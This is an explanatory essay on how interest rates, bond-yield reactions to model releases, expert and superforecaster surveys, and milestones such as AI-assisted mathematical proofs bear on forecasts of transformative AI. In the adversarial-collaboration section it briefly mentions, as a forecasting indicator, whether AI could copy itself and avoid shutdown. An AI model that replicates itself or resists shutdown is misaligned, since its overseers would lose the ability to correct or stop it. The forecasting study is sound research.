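Interest rates are useful because expecting either extinction or fast growth from AI would raise them. Share prices are a worse guide. Extinction would make every share worthless, while fast growth would raise both profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them. The profits might also go to a company whose shares the public cannot buy, or governments might seize them.

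The forum post calculates how different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive would affect the 30-year real interest rate as of early 2023. Its model assumes that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

| Forecast for transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
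| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% in the 45% scenario increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Past data support the direction of the effect but suggest that it is smaller than one-for-one. Chow and colleagues compared professional growth forecasts with real interest rates across dozens of countries. On average, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates. By that estimate, expecting 10% growth instead of 2% would raise real rates by about 4 points, not 8. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, so other causes dominate in normal times.

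### Real rates in late 2026

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate on American government bonds was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. By 23 November 2026 the thirty-year real yield had risen to 3.19%, while five-year and ten-year bonds yielded 2.58% and 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) from the German finance site aktiencheck.de. On 19 November the government had sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

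If AI were the only cause, a rise of 1.6 points in the 30-year rate would correspond to a probability of transformative AI by 2043 of between 20% and 45% in the 2023 model. But inflation and expected increases in the Federal Reserve's interest rate are a more ordinary explanation. Prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) links the high yields to a rate increase expected in December. Traders were expecting about four increases by September 2027.

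One way to look past the Federal Reserve is to calculate what investors charge for the distant future alone. Thirty years at 3.19% is equivalent to ten years at 2.78% followed by twenty years at about 3.4%:

$$\frac{30\times3.19\%-10\times2.78\%}{20}\approx3.4\%$$

A real interest rate of 3.4% from 2036 to 2056 is far below the double-digit rates that explosive growth would bring, but it is consistent with a modest chance of such growth. The rate may overstate even that chance, because investors demand extra interest for the risk of tying up money for so long. High real rates also don't prove that a transformation is coming. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, near the height of the internet boom, and no transformation followed.

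Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have also been debating how AI might affect the natural rate of interest, the level that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

### Bond yields around AI releases

If markets take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when there is news about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, contrary to the simple theory, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks.

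Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast for general AI moved earlier, and yields fell clearly. For the other 13, it moved later, and yields showed no significant change. To check whether this was chance, they picked random dates in the same years thousands of times and measured yields around them. After allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested, a pattern as strong as the one for the good-news releases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time over 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% of the time over 30 days either side. A second kind of test gave weaker results. Dropping any single release made little difference.

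Taken at face value in the standard model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which is hard to believe. Three other explanations would let yields fall while investors became more optimistic about growth:

- AI may move wealth from workers to shareholders. If the people who hold safe bonds expect to lose income, they save more. Caleb Maresca has built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes its main result: growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
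- The rich save more of their income than others do, so an AI boom that enriches them could create a glut of savings.
- Faster growth would make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and, if markets fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. But the cost of insuring against an American default did not fall around AI releases as this explanation would suggest.

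The pattern may be fragile. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Both kinds of model use similar technology, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive shifted similarly around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought those forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Investors may care more about who profits from AI than about how fast it improves, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

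Even if their findings hold up, these studies make interest rates a less useful indicator. An observer who doesn't know whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields can't learn much from how high yields are.

### Whether traders can act on short timelines

A price reflects a belief only if people with enough money hold that belief. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth expect growth of 10% and the rest expect 2%. The average is 2.4%, so with *s* = 1 the real rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than if everyone expected 2%. Two or three Federal Reserve decisions could hide a difference of that size. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations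 had not shown up in interest rates.

In theory, a few well-informed traders could correct bond prices by betting heavily. Someone who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates do rise. A fund of long-dated inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that such a rise would be worth at least $1 trillion to people betting against American government bonds, and they doubt that skilled investors would pass up so much money. Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was making such a bet.

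Traders have weaker incentives to correct a market mistake about transformative AI than one about next year's inflation. Rates may fall before they rise, and a trader who bets on the rise but runs out of cash in the meantime loses everything, even if the forecast was right. The bet never pays if AI kills everyone before prices adjust, and if AI makes everyone rich, it pays when money matters least. The trader could instead borrow and spend now, which works even if prices never adjust, but few people can borrow very large sums for thirty years at the government's rate.

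Low rates should therefore count against a rapid transformation, but not decisively. Suppose the 30-year real rate has a 95% chance of staying below 5% through 2027 if no rapid transformation is coming, but only a 20% chance if one is coming, traders foresee it, and rates respond as the simple theory predicts. If rates do stay below 5%, someone certain that traders and rates would behave this way would lower a 5% probability of rapid transformation to 1.1%. Someone who gives that behavior a 30% chance, and otherwise expects rates to move as they would without a transformation, would lower it only to 3.9%.

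## Which indicators forecasters say would change their minds

Bond yields reveal investors' expectations only indirectly. Researchers can also ask forecasters directly which events would change their minds, and by how much. Because forecasters commit to their answers in advance, anyone can check later whether they changed their minds when the events happened.

### Conditional trees

The most thorough attempt to identify these indicators concerns human extinction rather than transformative AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned these events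 into 75 precise questions and used one-minute guesses to shorten the list.

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then spent more time on the remaining questions. For each event *c*, they estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of extinction, *U*, if it did. The chance of extinction if the event did not happen follows by arithmetic.

A question is informative if its answer is likely to move the forecast a long way. McCaslin and colleagues measured the size of a move from *p* to *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

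$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The value of information is the average move over both possible answers:

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\text{not }c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

They divided this by the value of a perfect question, whose answer would settle whether extinction happens. Suppose someone's forecast of extinction is 5%, and an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 17%, while its absence would lower it to 2%. The event has a likelihood ratio of about 4, and a question about it scores 15% of the maximum. No question about events before 2030 came close to that on average.

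The superforecasters, all sceptics, put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%. The table gives the factor by which each event would multiply their forecasts, and its score:

| Event | Sceptics: factor | Sceptics: score | Experts: factor | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
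| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 4.2% |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| No AGI that meets tests of alignment (doing what people intend) by 2070 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

Sceptics mostly wanted to see actual harm. Machines that matched human intelligence would not have changed their forecasts of extinction at all, but would be close to decisive evidence for someone forecasting transformative AI. So the ranking of indicators does not apply to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, although the method does.

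The scores are also fragile. One superforecaster gave the first event in the table a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast a hundredfold if it happened. The question scored 25% for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. The screening also worked poorly, since a question the researchers had picked at random from the rejects ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. When seven of the superforecasters returned to the subject in early 2024, two had raised their overall forecasts about fourfold, a larger change than most of the listed events were supposed to cause.

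Still, the interview questions about events before 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. People can already use the revenue question to update their forecasts. The sceptics gave that growth a 33% chance, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since grown about fourfold a year. Anyone who gave the average answers and now considers that growth almost certain should be nearly two and a half times as worried as they were in 2023.

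### Why the two sides stay apart

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading and debating, and the sceptics 80 hours, but neither group changed its views much. The participants also looked for near-term questions that might settle the dispute. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They estimated that answering one of the top questions would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

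Part of the reason is mathematical, since learning whether an event happened can narrow the gap between two forecasters on average only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose a worried expert at 20% would move to 30% if the event happened and to 10% if it did not, while a sceptic would stay near zero either way. If both give the event a 50% chance, the gap is equally likely to grow to 30 points or shrink to 10, so the average is still 20.

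The other reason is that the dispute was mostly about the distant future. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the dispute to different worldviews, including different ideas about which side has the burden of proof. Disagreements about whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years should be easier to settle, because we will know the outcome sooner.

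### What AI researchers would watch for

People who build AI might know better indicators. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

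Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would change the researcher's view. Coding ability came up eight times, more than anything else, and several people cited METR's time horizons. One proposed milestone was 10,000 lines of code without an error. Demonstrations of autonomous research, such as an AI training a modest language model almost by itself, came up five times. Overall productivity growth and measured uplift came up three times each, and one researcher suggested a tenfold uplift as the threshold.

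The most popular milestone was probably not the most informative. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Rapid progress in coding would therefore show that AI had mastered the part many of them considered easier. A researcher at a large technology company proposed a better test: whether models were improving at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on.

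Some milestones also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's staff passed the tenfold threshold in October 2026, but only in informal polls. One researcher planned to watch for a 40-hour time horizon, but METR's tasks became too easy to measure one reliably. A milestone is of little use unless people agree beforehand on who will measure it and how.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers see unreleased systems, but people who already believe in automated AI research are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies need to impress investors. With so few volunteers, the study is more useful for suggesting indicators than for showing what most researchers think.

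### Newman's list and Cotra's

Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists indicators for people outside AI companies. They include better reasoning, more capable agents, resistance to scams and trickery, adoption beyond enthusiasts, and continued geometric growth in spending on data centres. Newman also looked for at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that let AI keep learning from experience. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

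Newman said that slow, unreliable progress on several indicators would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. As of December 2026, progress is mixed, so his test is inconclusive. Spending has kept growing geometrically and coding agents are in heavy use, but METR and Epoch AI still found models inadequate at designing evaluations and doing office work.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in a contest to predict AI capabilities in 2025, puts more weight on what happens inside AI companies. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she regards observed productivity as the ultimate measure. She would also track how much decision-making companies hand over to AI, and what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code but people checked every line, that share would be zero.

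Cotra's indicators discriminate better than Newman's, but outsiders can observe few of them. She therefore wants companies to run randomised trials of their own tools and to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Otherwise a company could keep its strongest model secret while releasing products only slightly better than its rivals'. She doubts that confidential reports to a government agency would be enough, because a small staff might misread indicators that experts are still learning to interpret.

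Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for planners to reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off. The first is AI being able to complete software projects of several weeks by itself, and the second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that Claude "led" was 26% in August 2026. This is a slightly different measure, but planners could compare it with the second trigger if a company published it every quarter.

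### What moved the AI Futures Project

What forecasters say would move them can differ from what actually does. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months and explains the changes, so the two are unusually easy to compare. Its two longest-serving forecasters gave these medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
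| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

METR's time horizons explain most of the April revision. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

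In a simple calculation, the second change, lowering the required horizon from three working years to one, accounts for around 30% of the reduction in time. The longest 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours. If horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate, reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. Kokotajlo's actual forecasting model is more complicated, but a good part of his revision evidently came from a general impression of one AI model, which no list of indicators would have included.

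The August changes were smaller and came after the group added uplift and revenue to its methods. Lifland chose a later date than the model produced, partly because training data might run short and partly because such models tend to contain unnoticed mistakes. In November, METR's investigation of Anthropic prompted a further move towards earlier dates.

The group also grades its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In April 2026 the group estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. If that pace continued, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

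The grading's great strength is that the group wrote the scenario down first, with numbers and dates. But the forecasters grade their own predictions, and the result depends on which ones they include. Between April and August they dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the higher grade may not mean that progress sped up. Some of the scenario's political predictions have also failed, including one that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the grade.

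Many other forecasters changed direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that Benjamin Todd was the only person it tracks who moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. It notes that a good Bayesian should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

Forecasters who move in the same direction are not necessarily making a mistake, since they were all reacting to the same news. It would be more worrying if one forecaster kept moving the same way, because they could then have anticipated the next move. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026, but that is weak evidence of such a pattern, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

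### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

Broader groups of experts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. Under the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system had to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

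The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, so their overall probability of it happening by 2039 is about 20% (80% × 25%).

An Automated Coder is a far narrower milestone, which explains only part of the gap between 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2027. In November the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel gave a lower chance that a similar milestone would arrive by 2039.

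Such dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The panel's own answers show a similar gap. Its experts gave a 35% chance on average that by 2040 AI would matter to society at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI, but they gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

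When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. At METR's long-run doubling time, reaching eight hours would take about 16 months, until late summer 2027. The experts evidently expected a sharp slowdown, and a reader who sees no sign of one has reason to expect later milestones sooner than the panel did.

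### Mathematics as a test

The largest surprise of 2026 came from mathematics. In August and September 2025, Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The experts put the probability at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

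About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

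Forecasters on the website Metaculus had been no closer, with a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem. But their question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), had only 17 forecasters and stricter criteria, since the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the result.

After AI's earlier successes, people could still object that the famous problems it had solved happened to suit it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. He expects the methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including ways to make AI better at building AI. Understanding AI says that is possible, but also that models might solve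 the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

How far the result should move the probability of rapid transformative AI depends on which of them is right. If the panel's 20% by 2030 was spread evenly over the period, the chance of success in the first year was 4% or 5%. Someone with a 10% credence in a fast future might have given success that year a 5% chance overall. If they gave it a 20% chance in fast futures and 3.3% in ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 6, and success should raise their credence to 40%. If they thought mathematics had little to do with the rest of AI research, they might have given it 6% and 4.9%, and success should raise their credence only to 12%.

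There is some evidence that discovery has also sped up in other fields with checkable answers. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares rates of discovery before and during 2026. People reported 39 security flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL in just over seven months of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, even before the autumn's results.

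Progress in optimisation (making programs faster or more efficient) had not clearly accelerated on any of METR's seven measures. The chess program Stockfish was still improving by about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one small change. A computer can score such improvements automatically, so easy checking evidently does not guarantee rapid progress. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction because optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research.

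METR suggests some explanations that would make the result less reassuring. People may have spent far more on AI to find security flaws than to speed up chess programs, and AI companies may be keeping their best algorithmic discoveries secret. The second explanation fits METR's later finding that Anthropic's internal progress had sped up.

A clear acceleration in public optimisation records is therefore worth watching for. Suppose it has a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 in fast futures and a 15% chance in ordinary ones. Seeing it would raise the probability of a fast future from 10% to 27%, and not seeing it by then would lower that probability to 6%.
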